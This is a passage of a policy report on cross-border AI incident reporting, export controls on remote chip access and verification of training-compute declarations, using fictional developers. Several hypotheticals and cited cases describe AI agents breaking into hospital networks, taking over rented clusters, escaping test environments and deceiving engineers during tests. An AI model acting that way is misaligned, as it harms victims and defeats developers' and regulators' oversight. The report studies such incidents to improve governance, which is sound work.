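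BIS can point out that "for" is broader than "to". It also stated in May 2026 guidance that the licence requirement based on where a company is headquartered predated the Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But in the same guidance, it told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips if they otherwise followed the regulations. An operator could reasonably have read this as permission to continue.

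Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past services contestable, and National Law Review criticises them as retroactive. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney is more cautious in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), but also says the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access.

BIS says companies that violated section 744.23 "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". If a data centre that relied on the earlier advice discloses the service, it may appear to admit a violation that it does not believe it committed. But if it applies for a licence by 17 February without disclosing the service, BIS will learn from the application that it was already serving a restricted company. Katten recommends that companies consult a lawyer before disclosing anything.

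Nvidia seems to have anticipated part of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that, earlier in November, Nvidia told data centres that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. That limit resembles BIS's 50% test for past services, but meeting Nvidia's limit would not be enough to comply with section 744.24. A site with 2,000 H100s that gave 49% of its capacity to one Chinese company would provide 15.5 million TPP and still need a licence.

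### Customer information that a data centre cannot supply

Under the customer checks, a data centre that cannot provide information creates the same presumption of knowledge as one that refuses. The Malaysian chip owner cannot provide it because only the reseller knows who the final customers are. It would have to persuade the reseller to identify them, and the reseller might worry about losing those customers to the chip owner. A confidentiality clause or a privacy law in the host country could also prevent disclosure.

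BIS has reason to treat both cases alike, because if ignorance were an excuse, restricted companies could rent through resellers that kept no ownership records. The presumption gives data centres and resellers a commercial reason to collect ownership information, since a data centre that cannot provide it may find it hard to buy more chips.

Part of the burden falls on data centres with no restricted customers, because suppliers who cannot resolve the doubt may refuse to ship to them. Katten recommends contracts that prohibit use by restricted companies and let the data centre audit customers and suspend or end their access. Such clauses might reassure a supplier, but they are weaker evidence than the identities of the customer and its parent company.

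An independent auditor could instead examine the reseller's records and confirm only whether any restricted company had access above the threshold, so the supplier would not need every customer's name. However, BIS would have to accept the auditor's statement as "sufficient information", and the auditor would still depend on the reseller for complete records.

### Enforcing the rule abroad

BIS has experience inspecting goods abroad. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that the agency completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after shipment. Officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the total.

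These figures cover all kinds of controlled goods and average only about 25 checks per country. A physical inspection is also better suited to finding missing chips than to identifying remote users. An inspector in Johor Bahru could count Calder's 40,000 chips and compare their serial numbers with shipping records. To find the Singapore company, the inspector would need the reseller's contracts and the network or account records showing who was using the chips.

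BIS has become more active against companies that break export rules, with civil and criminal penalties rising from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a few large cases can account for much of a rise like this, and one $95 million penalty in July 2025 concerned exports of chip-design tools. The total is therefore weak evidence of BIS's ability to monitor cloud services.

Political support within the government may also affect enforcement. BIS states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. BIS must still process the licence applications and investigate violations.

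BIS's greatest power over a foreign data centre is probably its control over future supply. It can refuse licences for new chips or put the operator on the Entity List, which restricts the operator's access to American goods. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. These threats matter most to operators and countries that want more American chips. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose by serving a restricted company and withholding the records.

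## China and the countries that host chips for foreign developers

Lanhe, a fictional AI developer in Shanghai, owns the Singapore software company that rents 1,000 H100s near Johor Bahru. In a year at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train one model above the EU's threshold. Lanhe offers its model to the Chinese public as a chatbot and to businesses as an agent. Its training logs are in Shanghai, its subsidiary's contract with the reseller is in Singapore and the hardware readings are in Malaysia. The laws of all three countries affect who must report and who may see the records, and new chips at the site may also need a US licence.

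### China's incident levels and deadlines

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the underlying duties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) notes that the measures add a common procedure for all "network operators" in China, including foreign companies.

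The CAC's guidelines sort incidents into four levels. The table gives some of the thresholds listed in Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. An incident falls into a level if it meets any one of that level's thresholds.

| Level | Personal information leaked | Direct loss | Outage of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | More than 100 million people | More than RMB 100 million | Everything for 6 hours, or main functions for 24 hours |
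| Major | More than 10 million | More than RMB 20 million | Everything for 1 hour, or main functions for 3 hours |
| Relatively major | More than 1 million | More than RMB 5 million | Everything for 10 minutes, or main functions for 30 minutes |
| General | Fewer | Less | Shorter |

Lawyers disagree about whether operators must report incidents at the lowest level, "general". Latham & Watkins read the measures as requiring a report of every incident. But Article 4, in the English translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, requires operators to report only the top three levels. Morgan Lewis and Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* also describe a minimum threshold, so the narrower reading is probably right.

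The deadline depends on who runs the network:

| Operator | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The agency that protects that infrastructure, and the police |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | 2 hours | The body's own cyberspace office |
| Everyone else | 4 hours | The provincial branch of the CAC |

Lanhe would normally have four hours to report an incident, compared with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice. As in the EU and California, the time appears to run from when the operator becomes aware of the incident.

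The first report covers the affected system, the time and place, the harm, the likely cause and any leads on the attacker. An operator that does not know the cause can send the basic facts first. The operator must file a full analysis, including who was responsible, within 30 days of resolving the incident. Penalties are heavier if a late or false report causes serious harm, while an operator that took proper precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. China therefore has a version of the protection for candid reports that US officials were still debating in November 2026.

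Under one article, an operator's contracts must require its cybersecurity and system maintenance providers to tell it about incidents and help with the report. A company that maintained Lanhe's servers in Shanghai would have to accept such a clause. A company that only rents out chips might not count as a maintenance provider, and Lanhe has no contract with the chip owner in Johor Bahru anyway.

### Model behaviour and systems abroad

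The measures define an incident as damage to networks, information systems or data that also harms the country, society or the economy. They do not mention AI, but their list of possible causes is open-ended, so an AI agent could cause a reportable incident.

Suppose Lanhe's agent, running in Johor Bahru, broke into a hospital's network in Chengdu and caused direct losses of RMB 6 million (more than $800,000). The hospital would have to report the incident because it operates a network in China. Lanhe may not have to, because the duty seems to fall on the operator of the harmed network, and Lanhe's own network would be undamaged. The CAC could then receive a report within hours from a hospital that did not know an AI agent was responsible, but no report from the developer.

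If the agent instead took over the rented cluster, the damage would be in Malaysia. Lanhe would probably not have to report this unless the cluster was also serving the chatbot to users in China. In that case, the CAC could argue that Lanhe was providing a service through Chinese networks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's trial emergency plan for data-security incidents explicitly covers only incidents inside China. If the agent only deceived Lanhe's engineers during a test, nothing would have been damaged, and the reporting measures would not apply.

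A different Chinese rule comes closer to covering hazards. Since January 2025, the Network Data Security Management Regulations have required companies to report security defects and vulnerabilities in their network products or services within 24 hours if the flaws threaten national security or the public interest. Latham & Watkins point out that this includes risks that have not yet caused harm. A flaw that let Lanhe's agent out of its test environment might qualify. A model's tendency to deceive its developer is less likely to, because it is not a security defect in the usual sense.

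The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Because coverage depends on where the users are, Lanhe's chatbot is covered even if it runs on Malaysian chips. Under Article 14, Lanhe must remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the chatbot, Lanhe must restrict the user, keep records and report that too. The article sets no deadline in hours or days.

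These duties concern banned content and misuse by people. An attack on a hospital that an agent started on its own initiative would be neither, although officials might stretch the article to cover it. The measures also exempt research and development that does not serve the Chinese public, so they would not cover an escape during internal testing like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

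### Training compute in Chinese law

Neither set of measures requires a developer to report its training compute. But Article 19 of the generative AI measures lets officials ask about the source, size and type of the training data and how the algorithm works, and the company must provide technical help. If officials learned the number of training tokens this way and also obtained the number of parameters, they could estimate the compute with the formula the EU uses.

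JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide by Japan's trade promotion agency, reports that China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. The amendment added an article on AI that provides for support for computing infrastructure and closer monitoring of risks, but it sets no compute threshold.

Chinese authorities may still have compute figures from other sources, such as local permits for data centres or unpublished requests. They can also demand Lanhe's own logs, since the company is in Shanghai. The readings from the Malaysian cluster are much harder for them to obtain, so they would have the same difficulty with Lanhe that the European Commission has with Calder.

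### What Malaysia and Singapore require

Both host countries have compulsory rules for cybersecurity and personal data, and voluntary guidance for AI:

| | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incidents | Operators of designated critical infrastructure notify at once, give details within 6 hours and add more within 14 days | Owners of designated critical infrastructure notify within 2 hours |
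| Personal data breaches | 72 hours, for breaches likely to cause significant harm | 3 days after the company judges the breach notifiable |
| AI incidents | Voluntary national guidelines from 2024 | Voluntary framework from 2024 |

The cybersecurity deadlines come from Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024, Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018, and their regulations. They apply only to infrastructure that the government has designated as critical, which does not automatically include AI data centres. Singapore amended its act in 2024 to let the government also designate major cloud and data-centre providers and require them to report certain incidents. These reports cover attacks on the service and interruptions to it. If Lanhe's agent attacked someone else while the cluster kept running normally, the data-centre operator might have no way of noticing the attack and nothing to report.

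The duty to report a data breach falls mainly on the company that decides why and how to use the personal data. For Lanhe's training data, that is Lanhe or its subsidiary, not the chip owner.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) shows that Singapore's AI framework adds few duties for developers. The framework recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness but does not set that level. Singapore also publishes detailed methods for testing models, including named attacks to try, but does not require developers to use them. In early 2026, Malaysia was drafting an AI governance bill that could add duties for developers.

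Neither country's cybersecurity or data-protection act requires a developer or chip owner to report training compute. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export, tranship or transit advanced AI chips of US origin. The permits give the trade ministry a record of chips that leave or pass through the country, but not of chips that stay in Johor Bahru and are rented out.

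In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men under ordinary fraud law for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. A minister said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might have contained Nvidia chips. A fraud case can give investigators access to contracts and emails that no reporting rule covers, but only after they suspect a crime.

### Laws that could keep records from a foreign authority

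China has the strictest restrictions on disclosure. Article 36 of its Data Security Law prohibits organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal information. Authorities can fine a company that breaks Article 36 up to RMB 1 million or, if the consequences are serious, fine it up to RMB 5 million and suspend its business. China's state-secrets law could also block disclosure, and a company may not know in advance which technical records officials would treat as secret.

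Suppose Lanhe sold its model in France and the European Commission asked for its training logs. The AI Office is an administrative regulator, so it is unclear whether Article 36 would treat it as a law enforcement body. A cautious company would seek China's approval before answering. If China refused, Lanhe could be fined by the EU for answering incompletely or penalized by China for handing over all the logs. The EU's maximum fine is far higher than China's, but losing permission to operate in China could cost Lanhe more than either.

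Article 36 covers data stored in China, so an authority might avoid the conflict by seeking records held elsewhere, such as the subsidiary's invoices in Singapore or the chip owner's readings in Malaysia. The EU also requires a foreign developer to give its representative a copy of the technical documentation, which includes the training compute. Because Lanhe would send that copy to a private representative before any authority asked for it, Article 36 might not apply, although China's general rules on sending data abroad still could.

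Malaysia's and Singapore's data-protection acts have no equivalent of Article 36. They restrict transfers of personal data to places without comparable protection, unless an exception such as consent applies. Most evidence about training compute, such as chip-hours, utilisation and power draw, is not personal data. An operator could remove engineers' names and IP addresses from an access log and still show how long the cluster ran.

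Confidentiality clauses are likely to be a bigger obstacle. Contracts for computing capacity often prohibit the provider from disclosing a customer's information unless the law requires it. A letter from the European Commission would not create a legal duty for a Malaysian chip owner, so complying with it could breach the contract. Lanhe could solve this by consenting to the disclosure, but an authority that suspects underreporting can't count on the developer's consent.

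### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea regulates developers more directly. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the act took effect on 22 January 2026 with an Enforcement Decree. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) explains that the act binds companies that develop AI and companies that use it in their products or services. A company that only rents out chips is in neither group.

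Korea's strictest safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. According to Schwab and colleagues, the model must also be state of the art and pose sufficiently serious risks. Lanhe's model, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside the Korean rules. Calder's model exceeds the Korean compute threshold by only 5%.

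Under Article 32, developers of qualifying models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. But Schwab and colleagues found that neither the act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting a serious incident. The ministry could therefore learn that Calder had a good monitoring system without learning about the incidents it had detected.

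A draft notice on how to carry out these duties, open for consultation in summer 2026, might close part of this gap. BSA, a lobby group for software companies, asked the ministry on 24 August to postpone the notice until the government had finished revising the act (BSA 2026).

A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it exceeds thresholds such as an average of one million daily users in the country. The representative submits the safety results, so the ministry has someone within its jurisdiction to contact. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises US companies to check their compliance before launching a product there. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The representative has no power to obtain records from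 a chip owner in a third country.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

South Korea is unusual even among countries that have written AI rules. Schwab and colleagues studied "AI middle powers", which matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer. Their sample of twenty jurisdictions includes South Korea, Singapore, India, Brazil, the UK and the EU, but not China or Malaysia. They chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages the team could read, so the results do not generalize to the rest of the world.

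The researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites up to 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if its rules addressed risks specific to such models. They excluded documents on defence and national security. This left 101 documents, from statutes to national strategies. They usually treated each relevant section as one "provision" and recorded whom it bound, what triggered it and the consequences of ignoring it. AI tools helped extract much of the text, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

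For serious incidents, the researchers looked for four elements: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting:

- Eight jurisdictions had none: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own and relied on EU law.
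- Only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third covers Brazil's courts, which must report harm from generative AI within 72 hours.
- Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires a model's developer to report a serious incident.

The EU's Article 55, which would apply to Calder and Lanhe, is not among the three because it requires reporting "without undue delay" rather than within a set number of days.

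Eight of the 27 provisions use reporting channels built for other purposes, and India, Israel and South Korea account for six of them. India's computer emergency response team already required reports of cyber incidents within six hours, and its guidance now lists attacks that use AI among those incidents. Israel uses its existing channels for reporting money laundering and privacy breaches. South Korea's financial regulator asks banks and other financial companies to report AI incidents "immediately" through its existing system, but this guidance is voluntary and sets no fixed period.

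An existing reporting channel that is also used for AI incidents already has staff and a known address. But its original reporting criteria still apply, so an AI failure that causes no data leak, service outage or suspicious payment may not require a report. Israel partly avoided this problem by telling companies to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

Only the EU and South Korea tie duties to the amount of compute used in training. Elsewhere, duties depend on a company's role or on how it uses the model, so the authority has no legal reason to ask for a compute figure.

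The study found no binding duty to report a near miss. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other findings because the researchers counted only duties triggered by actual harm, so a law requiring only near-miss reports would not have appeared in their data. They did find two non-binding texts that deal with harm before it happens. The EU's Code of Practice largely lets the developer judge whether a near miss undermines its safety case. The Korean financial guidance calls for a report as soon as a company is concerned that a systemic incident may occur.

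None of the rules requires an authority to combine reports from different developers, so no agency has the job of spotting a shared cause such as Irregular's misconfigured tests.

### How practice can differ from the text

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that a study of legal texts cannot show whether companies file reports, whether the reports are accurate or whether anyone acts on them. Their interviews and expert reviews give examples of guidance that companies treat as binding. Japan has no binding law in the sample, but an expert there told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's non-binding guidance would risk its licence. The researchers recorded only agencies' powers, so the study cannot show whether some agencies with strong powers on paper have too few staff to use them.

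The choice of documents also leaves out general laws that would apply to an AI incident. The study lists Switzerland as having no duty to report serious AI incidents, but since April 2025 operators of critical infrastructure there have had to report cyberattacks within 24 hours, and those could include an attack by an AI agent. A Swiss hospital might therefore report such an attack promptly while the developer reported nothing, as in the Chengdu example.

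To learn how well reporting rules work, researchers would need to know how many reports each authority received and how long after each incident they arrived, and to compare those reports with incidents that became public in other ways. For AI, much of that information is confidential or does not yet exist. The Australian government's timeline of the Medicare breach is a rare exception.

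## Passing incident reports between governments

After the break-in at Lyon, the European Commission might have a report from Calder and a French authority might have one from the hospital, while California would probably have neither. Three recent efforts could help governments use reports filed elsewhere: a common form, criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, and a warning channel between the United States and China.

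### The OECD's common form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, designed a reporting form that countries can use alongside their own rules. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes how the OECD chose the form's fields. The OECD collected 88 candidate fields from its scheme for classifying AI systems, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, an independent incident database and a portal for product recalls. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

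| Status | Fields |
|---|---|
| Mandatory (all seven) | Title; description; how the AI system is related to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material; severity; type of harm |
| Optional (examples from 22) | Date; country; name and version of the AI system; developer or deployer; steps to reproduce the incident; action taken |
| No field | Compute provider; location of the chips; training compute; a reference number shared between countries |

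A report could therefore be complete without the date, the country or Calder's name. A French official who received such a report from abroad would struggle to match it with the hospital's report. Countries can make more fields mandatory, and these three would be the obvious additions.

Many fields on the form offer a fixed list of answers, which makes reports easier to compare. Severity, for example, ranges from "hazard" to "disaster". The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the form can also record near misses.

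The OECD may have included no fields for chips because the sources it chose mostly describe AI applications, harms and faulty products. A submitter could name the chip owner under "additional information", but officials can't easily search free text, and a submitter such as a hospital would not know the owner's name.

The form is voluntary. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test it and planned to open the OECD's monitor to outside submissions in the same format. California's SB 53, enacted later in 2025, requires less information in a report and does not require a severity rating or a standard category of harm. A report containing only what SB 53 requires would therefore leave parts of the OECD form blank.

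### Deciding when to involve other governments

A common form does not tell an official which reports to pass on. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose criteria for that decision. They reviewed SB 53, the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, and incident rules from fields such as public health, nuclear safety and banking. From these they derived eight checks, which Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, summarise. An official would work through them in order:

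1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? Military uses, for example, are not.
3. Does it meet a trigger for immediate escalation?
4. Should officials assess it alone or together with related incidents?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. Does stopping its spread require coordination across borders?
7. Could irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
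8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

The result is an escalation that mobilises other governments, an alert that offers information or help, or no action. Gomez and colleagues leave the exact thresholds open so that governments with different tolerances for risk can use the same steps.

Three types of event trigger immediate escalation: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights; and an AI system's escape from its developer's control. Escalation doesn't require confirmed harm, because a developer that discovers a theft usually can't see what the thief does next. If someone stole Calder's weights and the model was dangerous enough, other governments would hear about the theft immediately, even if California's law required no report.

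The framework measures irreversible harm with a number, D, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Officials estimate D at four levels: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring the institutions or public trust it damaged. If the developer cannot regain control, D is 1 at that level and at the two after it. When the consequences are uncertain and may be irreversible, officials provisionally treat the incident as severe.

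A government can also qualify for an alert if it has no legal means to make a foreign developer fix a problem. Australia seems to have been close to this position after the Medicare breach, since it depended on OpenAI's cooperation for most of the facts.

### Triggers that lacked data

The researchers tested the framework on ten incidents from a public database and on altered versions of them. For each, they asked whether the checks would have led to escalation, at which step, and what evidence was available at the time. Two kinds of trigger lacked the necessary data:

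- **Patterns across companies.** Triggers for accumulating harm, shared failures and a rising frequency of incidents need data from several developers. No developer could apply them using only its own records.
- **Campaigns by states.** The Pravda/Doppelgänger disinformation campaign, which the researchers link to Russian military intelligence, produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services, investigative journalists and media auditors detected it.

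Under the proposal's pattern trigger, officials group minor incidents that have a common cause and fall within a set period. Shared infrastructure counts as a common cause, so the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models during Irregular's tests could form one group. But an authority would need both companies' reports, including the incident dates, which are optional on the OECD form.

The tests reveal gaps better than they show how often the framework would succeed, because the researchers chose the ten incidents for variety, judged their own framework and did not face the time pressure of a real emergency. They do consider that pressure when criticizing existing laws. For example, the EU's category for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations is hard to apply quickly, so they recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance.

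### The US–China channel

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on an incident channel at their summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November". The statement from China's State Council closely matches this, except that it uses "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November".

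Neither statement defines an incident. The best clue comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18–19 November.

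The day before that summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement in September also did not specify a starting date or what information the two sides would share.

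Experts suggest different thresholds in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If Calder's agent broke into a hospital in Chengdu and copied some files, the incident would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

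Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their own major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Chengdu example, the hospital might not mention an AI agent in any report it filed, and no federal statute would require Calder to tell the US government what it knew. The Chinese government could send a warning, but US officials might have no report to compare it with.

Staffing will also matter. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts to US–China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and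 follow up.

China may also hesitate to share evidence that the United States could use to enforce its export controls. Suppose Lanhe's agent attacked an American company from the rented chips near Johor Bahru. To help contain the attack, China might need to identify the cluster. US officials could then use that information to investigate whether the data centre needed a licence to serve Lanhe.

### Why the purpose of a report matters

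Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions, beginning with the policy goal. They consider two goals, learning and accountability. The table applies their dimensions to both and adds emergency response, which they do not cover and which needs its own rules.

| Dimension | Learning | Emergency response | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent a repeat | Limit harm that is under way | Hold a company responsible |
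| Who reports to whom | Companies and staff, to a body that cannot punish them | Whoever notices first, to an official on duty | Companies and the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Mainly safety failures | Any that could spread | Whatever the law covers |
| Level of risk | Hazards, near misses and harm | Harm under way or imminent | Mostly actual harm |
| Compulsory? | Usually voluntary | Compulsory for the most urgent cases | Usually compulsory |
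| Reporter's identity | Anonymous or confidential | Known to those responding | Known to the authority |
| What happens next | Wide sharing of the lessons | Fast sharing with those who can act | Audits or penalties |

These differences affect what one government can safely pass to another. Suppose Calder's agent is still inside the hospital's network. French responders need the server addresses and stolen passwords immediately, but few other people should see them. Developers elsewhere can learn from a later account that omits those details and the hospital's name. A regulator considering a fine needs Calder's name and the original logs, and Calder needs a chance to challenge that evidence.

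A report's purpose can also change when it crosses a border. If a US agency collected Calder's report to learn from the incident and passed it to France, a French prosecutor might use it as evidence. Calder would then have a reason to write less next time. The US agency could require France to ask permission before using the report for anything else. Allies might respect such a condition, but a rival government could ignore it without the sender finding out.

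An agency for learning from incidents, separate from the regulator, would help. Wei and Heim point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. Companies take part in its investigations partly to get information about the incident. A non-regulator also has less reason to avoid bad news than a regulator, which may worry that incident reports will make its own supervision look weak. That worry could be stronger if foreign governments also saw the reports.

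### One shared database or separate national systems

Governments could put all their reports in one database or keep national systems that use the same fields. The main argument for a single database is that it would make patterns, such as the common supplier in the Irregular case, easier to find. Patterns are hard to find in current databases because the databases use different fields and categories, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

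Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour a federated system, in which separate collections of reports are linked and the reports have standard contents. They would combine compulsory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from citizens. This suits incidents whose evidence is scattered. Wei and Heim give the example of pesticide injuries in the United States, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several agencies contribute information.

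Separate reporting systems make duplicate reports harder to spot. Calder, the hospital and the logistics company might each report the break-in at Lyon, and if they reported to different authorities, the combined statistics would show three incidents. A shared reference number would let officials link the reports, but they would still need to distinguish several reports of one event from separate events with the same cause. If they merged all the break-ins from Irregular's tests into a single entry, the record could omit some of the victims.

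A leak from a shared database would do more damage than a leak from a single national system. The OECD form has an optional field for the steps to reproduce an incident, and after the Hugging Face breach that field could have contained instructions for another attack. Anyone who broke into a national system would get only the reports stored there, although sending copies to other governments would give attackers more targets.

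Rival states could misuse a shared database without breaking into it. A government might read about a flaw in a foreign hospital's software before the hospital had fixed it. It could also file a false report to damage a foreign developer or to draw out technical details in reply. Stricter access rules would reduce these risks but would also hide some of the information that makes a single database useful.

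A workable compromise would be for governments to share an index of incidents and keep the full reports in national systems. The index could list the date, country, developer, model version, type of harm, severity and an official to contact. Governments would share logs and attack methods only on request, under rules that fit the purpose. Gomez and Machado similarly suggest that combining aggregated data from several companies could improve detection without a full data-sharing system.

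Urgent warnings would still need a direct channel outside the index, because requesting a full report takes time and the other government may refuse. Even an index entry with no technical details could reveal that an unnamed victim has a weakness. Close partners with compatible laws might therefore share more, while the United States and China would probably begin with brief alerts about specific incidents.

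Such an index could also fill the gap in the OECD form by naming the compute provider and the country where the chips are, with separate entries for training and for running the finished model. For Calder, the training entry would name the reseller and Malaysia, so the AI Office would know whom to ask for the chip-hours, though neither the reseller nor the chip owner would have to answer.

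## Checking a developer's compute figure against the chip owner's records

Suppose Calder trains a second, smaller model and rents the chips directly from two compute providers, A in Malaysia and B in Texas. Its technical documentation states that training used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the true figure is above the threshold, Calder probably has to report serious incidents involving the model to the AI Office.

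### Two providers and one declaration

Provider A logged 4,000 H100s for 60 days, and provider B logged 3,000 for 50 days. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the most they could have done together is:

**(4,000 × 60 + 3,000 × 50) chip-days × 86,400 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s ≈ 3.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

The actual total depends on utilisation:

| Utilisation | Provider A | Provider B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
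| 100% | 2.05 × 10²⁵ | 1.28 × 10²⁵ | 3.33 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.33 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 27% | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |

Calder's declaration fits 27% utilisation. That is plausible, but so are 30%, which reaches the threshold, and 40%, which exceeds it by a third.

No authority currently sees both logs. If utilisation was 40%, an authority that had only provider A's log would calculate 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and might conclude that Calder had declared too much. To check Calder's figure, it would also need provider B's log and an identifier for Calder that appears in both, such as a company registration number.

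Even with both logs, the authority would not know the utilisation. *Thomson* (2026) applies the EU's hardware formula to the training of its own family of language models. It estimates 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model, using utilisation measured on a smaller one. That is about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would give, and it implies an average utilisation of about 65%. At that rate, Calder's total would be 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A count of the operations each chip performed would settle the question. The common "GPU utilisation" reading would not, because it shows how much of the time a chip was busy, not how close it came to its top speed.

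Even a reliable count would not show which chip-hours belonged to this model. If utilisation was 40%, Calder could claim that about a third of the work went into failed experiments and running other models, which the EU does not count. That would bring the total back to 9 × 10²⁴. To check this, an authority would need job records that link particular chips and times to saved versions of the model.

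Compute structuring means splitting a training run to stay under a threshold. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that the risk is growing because newer training methods need less communication between clusters. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are optimistic that authorities could detect it using information cloud providers can realistically obtain. But each provider would first have to recognise that its share of the work was training.

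### Why matching figures are not enough

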